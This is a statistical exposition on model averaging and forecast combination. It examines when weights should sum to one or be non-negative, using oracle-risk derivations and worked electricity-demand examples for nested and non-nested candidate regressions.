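Some weighting methods produce weights that sum to one by construction. Bates and Granger scored each forecast by the inverse of its past mean squared error. Other forecasters use exp(−AIC/2), where AIC is a model selection criterion. These scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so the forecaster divides each by their total to get the weights. Mallows and jackknife averaging find the weights by minimising a criterion, so requiring them to sum to one is a separate decision.

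### Unbiased candidates

Suppose each forecast of y_t has the true mean μ_t as its expected value. The bias of the combination is then (Σ w_m − 1)μ_t, so unless μ_t is zero, the combination is unbiased only if the weights sum to one. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, wrote the expected squared error as

(1 − Σ w_m)²μ_t² + σ² + w′Vw,

where V is the covariance matrix of the forecasts' noise around μ_t. With the sum rule, the first term vanishes and only the variance is left to minimise.

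But the unbiased combination doesn't have the smallest expected squared error. Let v be the lowest variance w′Vw that sum-to-one weights can achieve, and let μ² be the average of μ_t² over time. Rescaling those weights to a total of s gives a variance of s²v and an average squared bias of (1 − s)²μ². The best total is

s = μ²/(μ² + v),

which is always below 1. If demand is about 100 and v = 4, the best total is 0.9996, and using it instead of 1 lowers the expected squared error by less than 0.002. If the forecaster measures demand as a deviation from its usual level and μ² is 4, the best total is ½. The part of the error that depends on the weights then falls from 4 to 2.

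Weights that sum to less than one pull the forecast towards zero, which may be an arbitrary point on the scale. If two forecasts both predict 20°C (68°F), weights that sum to 0.9 give 18°C, or 64.4°F, but the same weights applied in Fahrenheit give 61.2°F. Weights that sum to one give the same temperature on either scale. This is a good reason for the sum rule when the outcome has no natural zero, although subtracting the mean first or adding an intercept also solves the problem.

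Regressions that omit relevant predictors are generally biased, so the premise fails for most lists of candidate models. In the two-regression electricity example, the only unbiased sum-to-one average puts all the weight on the large regression.

| Weights (small, large) | Squared bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| ½, ½ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| ¼, ½ | 1.375 | 2.125 | 3.5 |

A forecaster who prefers the weights (½, ½) to (0, 1) has already accepted some bias to reduce variance. Moving to (¼, ½) likewise adds some bias to reduce variance.

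A weaker property is that the combination's residuals average zero over the sample. Zou and colleagues noted that this holds if each candidate's residuals average zero and the weights sum to one. The residuals of a least-squares regression with an intercept always average zero, even if the regression omits important predictors. When all the candidates are such regressions, the combination's average residual is (1 − Σ w_m)ȳ, where ȳ is the average outcome. If average demand is 100 and the weights sum to 0.95, the fitted values are 5 too low on average.

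### Granger and Ramanathan's three regressions

In 1984, Granger and Ramanathan compared three ways of regressing outcomes on past forecasts. Let F hold the forecasts, one column for each candidate, and let 1 be a vector of ones. The regression with free weights and no intercept gives

w_A = (F′F)⁻¹F′y.

Adding the sum rule gives

w_B = w_A − ρ(F′F)⁻¹1, where ρ = (1′w_A − 1)/(1′(F′F)⁻¹1).

With free weights and an intercept δ, the solution is

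w_C = w_A − δ(F′F)⁻¹F′1, where δ = 1′(y − Fw_A)/θ and θ = n − 1′F(F′F)⁻¹F′1.

The sums of squared residuals satisfy

RSS_B = RSS_A + (1′w_A − 1)²/(1′(F′F)⁻¹1) and RSS_C = RSS_A − θδ².

The sum-to-one regression therefore never fits the sample better than the free regression, and adding an intercept never worsens the fit.

As an example, take eight months in which two forecasts of demand are each either 9 or 11, and each of the four possible pairs occurs twice. Average demand is 10. A regression of demand's deviations from 10 on those of the forecasts gives coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3. The three methods then give:

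| Regression | Weights | Sum | Intercept | Squared residuals above the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-to-one | 0.600, 0.400 | 1 | none | 0.160 |
| Free | 0.5995, 0.3995 | 0.999 | none | 0.159 |
| Free with intercept | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |

Without an intercept, the free weights sum to almost one, because a lower total would make every forecast too low. With an intercept, they can sum to less than one without causing this bias. The combination is then 10 + 0.5(f_1 − 10) + 0.3(f_2 − 10), which pulls the forecast towards average demand instead of zero. If the forecaster subtracts 10 from all the data, the free weights without an intercept also become 0.5 and 0.3, but the sum-to-one weights do not change.

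Granger and Ramanathan concluded that it is best to add a constant and leave the weights free, and forecasts of quarterly hog prices supported this both in sample and out of sample. The in-sample result was certain in advance, but the out-of-sample result was not. Elliott and Liao compared estimated weights with the simple average for 6,648 groups of three professional forecasters of real GDP, and found that the estimated weights always did better in sample but only about half the time out of sample.

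A short calculation shows when the sum rule helps. Suppose the true mean is Fw_0 for some fixed weights w_0, the errors have variance σ², and the new outcomes occur at the same values of the forecasts. Imposing the rule removes one estimated coefficient, which lowers the total variance by σ². It adds a squared bias of

(1′w_0 − 1)²/(1′(F′F)⁻¹1).

The standard error of the estimated free total is σ√(1′(F′F)⁻¹1). The rule lowers the expected error if the true total is less than one standard error from one. In the eight-month example with deviations from 10 and σ = 1, the standard error is 0.5, so the rule helps if the true total is between 0.5 and 1.5. With 800 months of similar data, it helps only if the true total is between 0.95 and 1.05.

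Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, replied to Granger and Ramanathan that restrictions can make forecasts more efficient, and found small gains for forecasts of gross national product. Holden and Peel (1986), in *An empirical investigation of combinations of economic forecasts*, likewise argued that if the forecasts are unbiased, a combination that uses this fact is more efficient than an unrestricted one. Trenkler and Liski (1986) proposed an F-test for deciding whether to impose such restrictions. In long samples, a conventional 5 per cent test rejects the sum rule only when the estimated weights add up to a total more than about two standard errors from one, so it can keep the rule even when unrestricted weights would forecast better.

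### Serially correlated errors

Diebold gave a different argument for the sum rule in 1988. As Zou and colleagues set it out, the error of the combined forecast is

ŷ_t − y_t = y_t(Σ w_m − 1) + Σ w_m e_mt,

where e_mt = f_mt − y_t is candidate m's error. Even if the candidates' errors are unrelated over time, y_t may be persistent, with high months tending to follow high months. If the weights don't sum to one, the combined error includes a multiple of y_t and is generally persistent too.

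For example, suppose demand, as a deviation from its usual level, follows

y_t = 0.9y_(t−1) + ε_t,

where ε_t has variance 1 and is unpredictable. Two forecasters know 0.9y_(t−1), but each adds independent noise with variance 2. Their errors have no serial correlation. The best sum-to-one weights are (½, ½), and the best free weights are (0.405, 0.405).

| | Sum-to-one | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 2 | 1.81 |
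| Correlation between successive errors | 0 | 0.17 |

The free weights produce serially correlated errors, but their expected squared error is still almost 10 per cent lower, so errors without serial correlation are not necessarily the smallest. The correlation means that the forecaster could still use last month's error to improve the forecast. But the sum-to-one errors are also predictable, from the combined forecast itself. When that forecast is high, it tends to be too high, because part of its height is noise.

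The argument for making the weights sum to one is much stronger if the outcome has no fixed level to return to. If y_t is a random walk, its variance grows without limit, and so does the expected squared error of any combination of these forecasts whose weights have a fixed total other than one.

Making the weights sum to one removes only the y_t term from the combined error. The combined error can still be serially correlated if the candidates' own errors are, or if one candidate's error this month is related to another's last month.

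### Consistency when estimating a parameter

Hjort and Claeskens (2003), in *Frequentist Model Average Estimators*, studied averages of estimates of a single quantity θ, such as the effect of price on demand. Their theory, which Wang, Zhang and Zou (2009) summarised in *Frequentist Model Averaging Estimation*, lets the candidate models include different sets of uncertain predictors and assumes that the coefficients of these predictors shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. Under this assumption, if θ̂_m is the estimate from candidate m, √n(θ̂_m − θ) approaches a normal distribution for every candidate, though the bias and variance differ between candidates. Each candidate's estimator is therefore consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value as the sample grows.

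For the average,

√n(Σ w_m θ̂_m − θ) = Σ w_m √n(θ̂_m − θ) + √n(Σ w_m − 1)θ.

With fixed weights, the first term on the right also converges in distribution, but the last term grows without limit unless θ is zero or the weights sum to one. If the true effect of price is −2 and the weights sum to 0.9, the averaged estimate converges to −1.8 as the number of observations grows. Charkhi, Claeskens and Hansen kept the sum rule for this reason in *Minimum Mean Squared Error Model Averaging in Likelihood Models*, but allowed negative weights because this flexibility can lower the mean squared error.

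The assumption that coefficients shrink as the sample grows is essential. If income has a fixed effect on demand and is correlated with price, a candidate model that omits income converges to the wrong price effect. An average that gives this model a fixed positive weight is generally inconsistent, even if the weights sum to one. Critics of the 2003 theory questioned whether the assumption was realistic. In their *Rejoinder to the discussants* (2003), Hjort and Claeskens replied that they did not believe a coefficient changes when a sample grows from 100 to 101 observations. They used the assumption because it keeps squared bias and variance both of order 1/n, and so gives useful approximations for the sample at hand.

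For consistency, it is enough that the sum of the weights approaches one as the sample grows, even if it doesn't equal one in every sample. For unbiased estimates whose best sum-to-one average has variance v/n, the total that minimises mean squared error is θ²/(θ² + v/n). Its distance from one shrinks like 1/n, which is fast enough for the last term of the equation to vanish. The argument therefore rules out a fixed total other than one, but not every method that chooses the total from the data.

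In prediction, a fixed total other than one would also do badly in large samples. But choosing the total by the Mallows or cross-validation criterion takes the resulting bias into account. In the two-regression electricity example, the predictors that both regressions share have a signal of 6 and a variance of 2, so the best total is 6/(6 + 2) = ¾. With 100 times as many similar observations, the signal would be 600 and the best total 0.997.

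Bias in a coefficient also matters more to someone who wants to know the coefficient than to a forecaster, who can accept the bias if the combined predictions have a lower squared error. Suppose the estimated price effect is −2 with a standard error of 0.05. Weights that sum to 0.95 move the estimate by 0.1, or two standard errors, which could easily put the true effect outside a conventional confidence interval.

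Weights that sum to one still allow this kind of shrinkage for predictors that only some candidates include. The small electricity regression omits price, which amounts to setting its effect to zero, so an average with weights (½, ½) contains only half the price effect estimated by the large regression. *Focused Information Criteria* (Claeskens and Hjort, 2026) required the quantity of interest to have a clear interpretation in every candidate. In a prediction average, the prediction itself may be the only such quantity the regressions share.

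### Variance, shares and the ban on negative weights

Canen and Song (2025), in *Simple Inference on a Simplex-Valued Weight*, reported that researchers disagree about the value of simplex weights, and that the usual defence is that they make the combined forecast less variable. Simplex weights must sum to one and be non-negative, and these two restrictions have different effects. Aksu and Gunter compared regressions whose weights had to sum to one with regressions whose weights had to be non-negative. The following table compares the sum-to-one restriction with the box, which requires each weight to be between 0 and 1.

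| Property | Sum rule only | Box only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased candidates always give an unbiased combination | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adding a constant to all the candidates' forecasts adds the same constant to the combination | Yes | No | Yes |
| Every weight has a fixed limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| The combination always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts | No | No | Yes |

The sum rule alone leaves one fewer weight to estimate, but it allows extreme pairs such as (20, −19). In the eight-month example with forecasts near 10 and no intercept, the total of the two free weights has a standard error of 0.035σ, while their difference has a standard error of 0.5σ. The rule fixes the total, which the data already determine well, and leaves the difference uncertain. For given candidates, it can also require a more variable combination, as in the two-regression electricity example.

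Requiring the weights to be non-negative limits how much they can differ. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have error variances of 1 and 4 and an estimated covariance of 1.6. The best sum-to-one weights are (4/3, −1/3), with an apparent variance of 0.8. If negative weights are not allowed, the best choice is (1, 0), with a variance of 1. But if the true covariance is 1, the weights (4/3, −1/3) have a variance of 1.33, and (1, 0) is the best choice even when negative weights are allowed.

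Zou and colleagues described a general form of this result for unbiased forecasts. Adding non-negativity to the sum rule has the same effect as reducing some of the estimated variances and covariances and then applying the sum rule alone. In the example, the covariance falls from 1.6 to 1 and the second variance from 4 to 2.8. Requiring non-negativity helps if the original estimates exaggerated how closely the errors move together, but it discards useful information if they were accurate.

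Weights that are non-negative and sum to one can also be read as each candidate's share of the forecast, so that a weight of 0.3 would mean a candidate contributes 30 per cent. These shares apply to the candidates and not to the predictors within them. In the electricity example, the weights (½, ½) include the effects of temperature and day length in full, because both regressions contain them.

The weights may not be unique. For the main criterion they studied, Charkhi and colleagues showed that the weights can be unique only if there are at most q + 1 candidate models, where q is the number of uncertain predictors. With 20 uncertain predictors, that limit is 21 of the 1,048,576 possible subsets. Requiring every weight to be between 0 and 1 does not guarantee a unique solution either. Charkhi and colleagues saw no need for that requirement, because they argued that the individual weights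 are of little direct interest when the goal of averaging is a more accurate estimate.

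## What can freer weights gain when the candidates are nested?

For nested candidates, splitting the risk into blocks gives the exact oracle risk of every weight set and separates the effect of requiring weights to sum to one from the effect of banning negative weights. If the smallest model has few coefficients, dropping only the sum requirement lowers the oracle risk very little. Allowing negative weights as well can lower it greatly, but only if later blocks matter more than earlier ones.

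### The constraints in cumulative weights

The cumulative weight γ_m multiplies the contribution of block m, and γ_1 is the sum of all the weights. Requiring the weights to sum to one therefore sets γ_1 = 1, so the average includes the smallest model's fit without shrinking it.

Each weight is the difference w_m = γ_m − γ_(m+1), with γ_(M+1) = 0. If no weight is negative, γ_m cannot increase with m, so the average must shrink each block at least as much as the block before it.

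| Weight set | Condition on the cumulative weights |
|---|---|
| Simplex | 1 = γ_1 ≥ γ_2 ≥ … ≥ γ_M ≥ 0 |
| Sum-to-one | γ_1 = 1 |
| Box | γ_M and each drop γ_m − γ_(m+1) between 0 and 1 |
| Peng's relaxed set | every γ_m between 0 and 1 |
| Free | none |

The box allows γ_1 to exceed 1, but the oracle's γ_1 never does, because lowering any γ_m above 1 to exactly 1 reduces both bias and variance. For the oracle, dropping the sum rule therefore only allows γ_1 to be less than 1.

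### The oracle risk of each set

Block m has signal a_m and estimation variance s_m. With g_m = a_m/(a_m + s_m) for the block's best factor, its contribution to the risk is

a_m(1 − γ_m)² + s_mγ_m² = (a_m + s_m)(γ_m − g_m)² + a_ms_m/(a_m + s_m).

Free weights can set every γ_m to g_m, which removes the squared term. Writing B for the signal that no candidate captures, the free oracle risk is

R_free = Σ a_ms_m/(a_m + s_m) + B.

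Every g_m is between 0 and 1, so these weights also belong to the relaxed set that Peng studied. His set and the free set therefore have the same oracle risk. His set drops both the sum rule and the ban on negative weights, so comparing it with the simplex cannot show which restriction matters.

Sum-to-one weights must set γ_1 = 1 but can still use the best factor for every other block. The first block then costs s_1 instead of a_1s_1/(a_1 + s_1), a difference of

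s_1²/(a_1 + s_1).

The best simplex weights have the same risk as the best sum-to-one weights if the signal-to-noise ratios a_m/s_m never rise from the second block on. The best factors then never rise either, so the best sum-to-one weights are non-negative. The gap in risk between the best simplex weights and the best free weights is then s_1²/(a_1 + s_1).

If the ratios rise somewhere, the simplex rules out the best factors. Suppose block 3 has a higher ratio than block 2, so that g_3 > g_2, and that γ_2 > γ_3. If γ_2 is above g_2, lowering it a little reduces the risk. Otherwise γ_3 is below g_3, and raising γ_3 a little reduces the risk. The best simplex weights must therefore have γ_2 = γ_3.

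Two blocks with the same factor act as one block whose signal and variance are the sums of theirs. The candidate that contains the first but not the second gets a weight of γ_2 − γ_3 = 0 and drops out of the average. If the pooled block has a higher ratio than the block before it, those two must also be pooled. Pooling ends when no block after the second has a higher ratio than the block before it.

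Peng's theorem gives the resulting risk. If A_l and S_l are the signals and variances of the blocks that remain after pooling, the simplex oracle risk is

R_simplex = s_1 + Σ A_lS_l/(A_l + S_l) + B,

where the sum starts at the second block. The first block is never pooled, because its factor is fixed at 1.

The step-by-step pooling in Peng's proof gives the right list, but Peng also described it as the largest list whose ratios never rise, which can be a different one. Suppose σ² = 1 and five single predictors follow the first block, with signals of 6, 5, 9, 0 and 1. Pooling 5 with 9 gives a ratio of 7, which is above 6, so the first three predictors form one block and the last two form another. These two blocks have a combined risk of 3.28. A longer list that pools only the 9 and the 0 has ratios of 6, 5, 4.5 and 1, which also never rise, but its risk is 3.83.

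### An example with three blocks

Suppose σ² = 1 and three candidates have 5, 10 and 15 predictors. The three blocks have signals of 20, 5 and 20, and together they capture all of μ.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal a_m | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Variance s_m | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Best factor g_m | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Lowest risk a_ms_m/(a_m + s_m) | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |

The smallest model has a variance of 5 and omits a signal of 25, so its risk is 30. The middle model has a variance of 10 and omits a signal of 20, so its risk is also 30. The largest model omits no signal and has a risk of 15, so it is the best single model.

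With free weights, each block uses its own best factor (0.8, 0.5 and 0.8), for a total of 4 + 2.5 + 4 = 10.5. Subtracting the next block's factor from each one gives the weights 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and, for the last block, 0.8.

If the weights must sum to one, the first factor rises to 1, so the first block contributes 5 instead of 4. The total is then 5 + 2.5 + 4 = 11.5.

With **simplex weights**, the first block again adds 5 to the risk. The third block has a higher ratio than the second, so the two must share a factor. Together they have a signal of 25 and a variance of 10, which gives a factor of 25/35 = 0.714 and a risk of 25 × 10/35 = 7.14. The total risk is 12.14.

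With **box weights**, blocks 2 and 3 must still share the factor 0.714, but the first block can use 0.8, which satisfies the constraint because it is higher than 0.714. The total is 4 + 7.14 = 11.14.

| Choice | Cumulative weights | Weights | Oracle risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 15 |
| Simplex | 1, 0.714, 0.714 | 0.286, 0, 0.714 | 12.14 |
| Sum-to-one | 1, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 | 11.5 |
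| Box | 0.8, 0.714, 0.714 | 0.086, 0, 0.714 | 11.14 |
| Free | 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.3, −0.3, 0.8 | 10.5 |

The negative weight on the middle model lets the average keep most of the third block while halving the second. With non-negative weights, the average must keep at least as large a share of the second block as of the third.

Dropping the sum rule lowers the oracle risk by 1 here, whether or not negative weights are allowed. Allowing negative weights lowers it by 0.64, with or without the sum rule. Free weights therefore have an oracle risk 13.5 per cent below that of simplex weights. With 100 observations and new outcomes at the same predictor values, the expected squared forecast error falls by 1.5 per cent, from 1.121 to 1.105.

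### What the sum rule alone can cost

The gain from dropping only the sum rule is limited, whatever the order of the blocks. To see why, take the best box weights and raise γ_1 to 1 without changing any other cumulative weight. This adds the missing weight, 1 − Σ w_m, to the smallest model. No other γ_m exceeds 1, so the new weights are in the simplex.

Only the first block's risk changes, from a_1(1 − γ_1)² + s_1γ_1² to s_1. The increase is at most s_1, which equals k_1σ², where k_1 is the number of coefficients in the smallest model. The simplex oracle can do no worse than these new weights, so

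R_simplex ≤ R_box + k_1σ².

The same step turns free weights into sum-to-one weights, so the bound also holds when negative weights are allowed.

The first block's risk is at least a_1s_1/(a_1 + s_1), so the increase is at most s_1²/(a_1 + s_1). For a given variance, this sharper bound falls as the smallest model's signal grows. Dropping the sum rule reduces risk by at most half of k_1σ² if the signal equals the variance, and by at most a tenth if the signal is nine times the variance. In the three-block example, k_1σ² is 5 but the sharper bound is 1, which is exactly the reduction from dropping the sum rule.

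This amount is very small for most lists. If the smallest model has only an intercept, average demand is 100, σ² = 1 and there are 50 observations, the first block has a signal of 500,000 and a variance of 1. Dropping the sum rule then saves at most 0.000002. Even if average demand were zero, the saving could be no more than σ², the variance from estimating one coefficient.

The saving can matter when every candidate includes a large group of weak predictors. Suppose every regression includes the same 20 control variables, and their total signal is only 20σ². Simplex weights must keep all 20 estimated coefficients in full, which adds 20σ² to the risk. Halving their contribution would add only 10σ². The 10σ² saved may be a large share of the total risk if the other blocks are small.

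### Adding a candidate that predicts zero

The forecaster can remove the restriction without changing the weight set by adding a candidate that always predicts zero. This candidate has no coefficients, so it becomes the smallest model in the list and k_1 = 0. The bound then shows that dropping the sum rule brings no gain.

If the new candidate has weight w_0, the weights on the original candidates must sum to 1 − w_0 for the full list to sum to one. The original weights can therefore have any total from 0 to 1 under the simplex, and any total at all if negative weights are allowed. In the three-block example, the best simplex weights are 0.2 on the zero prediction and 0.086, 0 and 0.714 on the original candidates, with a risk of 11.14. The weights on the original candidates are the same as the best box weights. The best sum-to-one weights, in the same order, are 0.2, 0.3, −0.3 and 0.8, and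 their risk is 10.5, equal to the free oracle's.

For nested candidates, then, choosing between the simplex and the box amounts to deciding whether zero is a sensible forecast to include. It is not sensible if the outcome has no natural zero. Some candidate lists already include a zero forecast. Peng and colleagues, for example, considered all subsets of the predictors, including the empty subset, which predicts zero.

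With the extra candidate, software written for the simplex also gives the right box weights. The zero prediction has residual y and weight 1 − Σ w_m, so it supplies the term (1 − Σ w_m)y that formulas based on residuals otherwise omit. The analyst only needs to add one column of residuals equal to y, with a parameter count of zero.

### What Xu and Zhang proved

Xu and Zhang found that the simplex and the box have asymptotically equivalent oracle risks, meaning that the gap between the two risks, divided by the simplex oracle risk, goes to zero as the sample grows. This holds for any number of candidates and however quickly the importance of the blocks declines.

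Their theorem allows errors with unequal variances or correlations. If Ω is the covariance matrix of the errors, the exact gap is

{tr(P_1Ω)}²/(μ′P_1μ + tr(P_1Ω)) ≤ tr(P_1Ω).

With uncorrelated errors of equal variance, tr(P_1Ω) is k_1σ², so the formula becomes s_1²/(a_1 + s_1) and the bound is the same as before.

Xu and Zhang assumed that the signal-to-noise ratios never rise along the list. They needed this for the exact formula, but the equivalence of the two risks does not depend on it. Setting γ_1 back to 1 adds at most tr(P_1Ω) to the risk for any order of the blocks, so the two risks are equivalent if this quantity becomes negligible relative to the simplex oracle risk. Their other assumptions help guarantee this by making the oracle risk grow without limit.

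The ordering assumption matters much more when weights can be negative. If the ratios never increase from the first block onward, the best free weights are non-negative and lie in the box, so Xu and Zhang's result covers free weights too. Without the assumption, the best weights in the simplex and the box still perform similarly, but free weights may do far better than both.

The gap can still matter in a given sample, even with equivalence in large samples. It is 8 per cent of the simplex oracle risk in the three-block example and an eighth in the electricity example with two regressions. But in the example with coefficients 1/j and 10,000 observations, the gap is only 0.0001, compared with a simplex oracle risk of 156. The first predictor in that example has a signal of 10,000 and a variance of 1.

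Xu and Zhang also looked at the opposite change, from the simplex to a grid of weights that are multiples of 1/N. Under the same assumptions, they proved that in large samples the grid raises the oracle risk by at most

R_single/(2N),

where R_single is the risk of the best single model. To see why, round each best factor to the nearest multiple of 1/N. For a block with a ratio above 1, the rounding costs at most s_m/(2N), and for any other block it costs at most a_m/(2N). The best single model pays s_m for each block it keeps and a_m for each block it drops, so the total is at most 1/(2N) of its risk.

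For N = 1, the grid allows only single models, and the bound becomes the earlier result that averaging can reduce the selection risk by at most half. For N = 2 in the 1/j example, the bound is about 50, and the risk actually increases by 16, from 156 to 172. Restricting the weights to multiples of one half therefore raises the risk by far more than the 0.0001 by which dropping the sum rule would lower it.

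The loss from restricting the weights to a grid depends on the list of candidates, unlike the equivalence of the simplex and the box. Xu and Zhang showed that in large samples this loss is substantial when the list is long enough and the ratios decline slowly, the same conditions under which averaging gains substantially over selection.

### When later blocks matter more

Negative weights help most when the order of the predictors is badly wrong. The next table returns to the example with coefficients 1/j and 10,000 predictors and observations. The last column reverses the order, so the least important predictor enters first.

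| Weights | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 199 | 10,000 |
| Simplex | 156 | 6,220 |
| Box | 156 | 6,219 |
| Sum-to-one | 156 | 157 |
| Free | 156 | 156 |

Free weights allow a separate shrinkage factor for each predictor, so the order of the predictors doesn't matter. The best simplex weights give every predictor after the first the same factor, because the signal-to-variance ratios rise along the list. They put 0.62 on the full regression and the rest on the smallest. This shrinks the most important predictor, whose signal is 10,000 times its variance, by the same factor as thousands of nearly useless ones.

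Dropping only the sum rule saves less than 1, as the bound requires. Allowing negative weights saves more than 6,000.

The gap widens as the sample grows. With a million predictors and observations in the same reversed order, the simplex oracle risk is about 622,000 and the free oracle risk is about 1,570. The simplex risk is proportional to n and the free risk to √n, so the risk per observation goes to zero only when the weights can be negative.

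Peng gave a general result of this kind. Suppose the largest candidate contains all the predictors, and let V_free be the total variance of the blocks whose signal is at least as large as their variance. Let V_simplex be the corresponding total after pooling, always including the first block. If the remaining blocks have a total signal no larger than a constant times V_free, then

R_free/R_simplex ≤ C · V_free/V_simplex

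for some constant C. In the reversed example with 10,000 observations, 100 predictors have a signal at least as large as their variance, so V_free is 100. Pooling leaves a large block that also meets this condition, so V_simplex is 10,000. The ratio of these variances is 0.01, and the actual ratio of the risks is 0.025.

In Peng's main example, the blocks have a fixed size, there are as many predictors as observations, and the ratios rise from the second block to the last. If the pooled block has a ratio of at least 1 and the number of useful blocks is a vanishing share of n, the free oracle risk grows more slowly than the simplex oracle risk. Peng noted that the best weights are then negative. This and the k_1σ² bound imply that the faster rate comes from allowing negative weights, not from dropping the sum rule alone.

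The two restrictions can also interact, so that dropping either one saves almost nothing but dropping both saves a lot. Return to the order with the most important predictors first, but put 50 useless predictors into every candidate and leave out the 50 least important of the others. The oracle risks are:

| Weights | Oracle risk |
|---|---|
| Simplex | 205.6 |
| Sum-to-one | 205.6 |
| Box | 205.4 |
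| Free | 155.6 |

Weights that sum to one keep the useless block in full. Box weights can shrink it, but only by shrinking every later block at least as much, including the most important predictors. Free weights remove it by subtracting it from the larger models, with a weight of almost −1 on the smallest model.

An analyst who knew that the order was wrong could avoid most of this risk by reordering the predictors, without using negative weights. An analyst who does not know the right order cannot count on reaching the free oracle risk. When the predictors are uncorrelated and enter one at a time, the free oracle risk equals the risk of the best simplex average of all subsets, which no estimator can generally match if any order is possible.

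When predictors are correlated, however, the ratios can rise whatever order the predictors enter in. Suppose electricity demand depends on income with a coefficient of 1 and on price with a coefficient of −1. Both predictors have mean zero and a mean square of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and there are 100 observations with σ² = 1. Either predictor alone has a signal of only 1, because the other's effect nearly cancels its own. Whichever enters second adds a signal of 19.

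If the candidates start with an intercept and add the two predictors one at a time, simplex weights must pool the predictors, and their oracle risk is 1 + 20 × 2/22 = 2.82. Sum-to-one weights of 0.5, −0.45 and 0.95 have a risk of 1 + 0.5 + 0.95 = 2.45, which is 13 per cent lower. Reversing the order of income and price leaves both risks unchanged.

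## What can freer weights gain when the candidates use different predictors?

With nested candidates, the sum rule alone does little harm, because each candidate contains all the predictors of the smaller ones. The case against the rule is strongest when each candidate captures a separate part of the mean. Suppose electricity demand rises 3 units above its usual level in a cold month, and another 2 when factories are busy. One regression uses only the weather, another uses only factory activity, and the two predictors are uncorrelated. In a cold month with busy factories, the regressions predict increases of about 3 and 2. The right forecast is their sum, 5, but every simplex average lies between 2 and 3.

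### Adding the parts instead of averaging them

Ando and Li (2017), in *A Weight-Relaxed Model Averaging Approach for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, derived the oracle weights for candidates with orthogonal groups of predictors, which means that P_jP_m = 0 for any two of them. The cross terms in the risk then vanish:

R(w) = Σ [a_m(1 − w_m)² + s_mw_m²] + B.

This is the formula for nested blocks, with each candidate's own weight replacing the cumulative weight. The signal a_m = ‖P_mμ‖² and the variance s_m = σ²k_m now refer to group m, and B is still the signal that no candidate captures. Each weight shrinks only its own group, so the best free weight is a_m/(a_m + s_m). The M weights can sum to anything from 0 to M.

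Suppose σ² = 1 and each group has five predictors, a signal of 20 and a variance of 5. The best free weight is 20/25 = 0.8 for every group, and each group adds 4 to the risk. If the weights must sum to one, the best weight is 1/M for each group.

| Choice | Risk with two groups | Risk with ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 25 | 185 |
| Simplex or sum-to-one | 12.5 | 162.5 |
| Box or free | 8 | 40 |

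With ten groups, sum-to-one weights keep only a tenth of each group's contribution and lose 81 per cent of the signal. The best free weights sum to 8. They all lie between 0 and 1, so the whole gain comes from dropping the sum-to-one rule rather than from allowing negative weights. Adding a candidate that predicts zero would not help, because it only allows the other weights to sum to less than one.

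Ando and Li argued that with uncorrelated predictors and negligible noise, every model should get a weight of 1. Pan (2021) argued in *Improved two-stage model averaging for high-dimensional linear regression* that each of the M models should instead get 1/M, which keeps the total at 1. But the formula supports Ando and Li. With two groups and no noise, weights of 1 reproduce the mean exactly, while weights of ½ leave a squared bias of 10.

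### How the list of candidates changes the answer

Requiring the weights to sum to one does much less harm if the list also includes a regression on all the predictors. If that regression has weight w_0 and the regression on group m alone has weight w_m, the average keeps a share w_0 + w_m of group m's contribution. With two groups, weights of 0.6 on the full regression and 0.2 on each small one sum to one and give both groups the ideal share of 0.8. With ten groups, the corresponding weights are 7/9 and 1/45. Arranging the same groups as a nested list works almost as well.

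| Candidates | Simplex risk, two groups | Simplex risk, ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 12.5 | 162.5 |
| Nested groups | 9 | 41 |
| Separate groups and the full regression | 8 | 40 |
| Free weights on any of these lists | 8 | 40 |

The full regression doesn't always close the gap completely. If one of the ten groups is useless, the risk is 36 with free weights and 38.9 with the best simplex weights. Any weight on the full regression adds some of the useless group's noise, and only a negative weight on that group could remove it.

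Correlation between the groups also changes the best total weight. Suppose two candidates use one predictor each, and the predictors have equal variances, equal coefficients and correlation r. Each regression picks up part of the omitted predictor's effect, so its coefficient is 1 + r times the true one. Without noise, weights of 1/(1 + r) on both candidates reproduce the mean. These weights sum to 2 when r = 0, 1.33 when r = 0.5, and close to 1 when the predictors are nearly identical.

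If the effects of correlated predictors offset each other, free weights on separate regressions may not help. In the earlier example with income and price, the coefficients were 1 and −1 and the correlation was 0.9. The best free weights on the two separate regressions are about 0.52 each, with a risk of 18.95, and weights of ½ are almost as good. A regression on both predictors has a risk of only 2.

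### More predictors than observations

A regression on all the predictors is not available when they outnumber the observations, because X′X has no inverse. Infinitely many coefficient vectors then typically fit the sample perfectly. Every leverage is then 1, so the delete-one formula fails.

The problem starts before there are as many predictors as observations. With 100 observations and 90 independent normal predictors, estimating the coefficients adds 10σ² to the expected squared forecast error at new predictor values. Chen, Jiang and Zhang's *Double Descent and Emergent Smoothing in Model Averaging Prediction* (2026) showed that this sharp rise in variance carries over from the candidates to their average.

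One way to define a full regression anyway is to choose the perfect fit with the smallest squared coefficients. Ando and Komaki (2023), in *On High-Dimensional Asymptotic Properties of Model Averaging Estimators*, studied averages of such fits with sum-to-one weights. (This is Ryo Ando, not the Tomohiro Ando who worked with Li.) For p uncorrelated predictors with a total signal of r² per observation, their formula for the error of a single fit with p > n is approximately

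(1 − n/p)r² + σ²/(p/n − 1).

With 100 observations and 2,000 predictors, the first term is 0.95r², so the fit misses most of the signal. Adding this fit to the list of candidates would not have the effect that the full regression had in the ten-group example.

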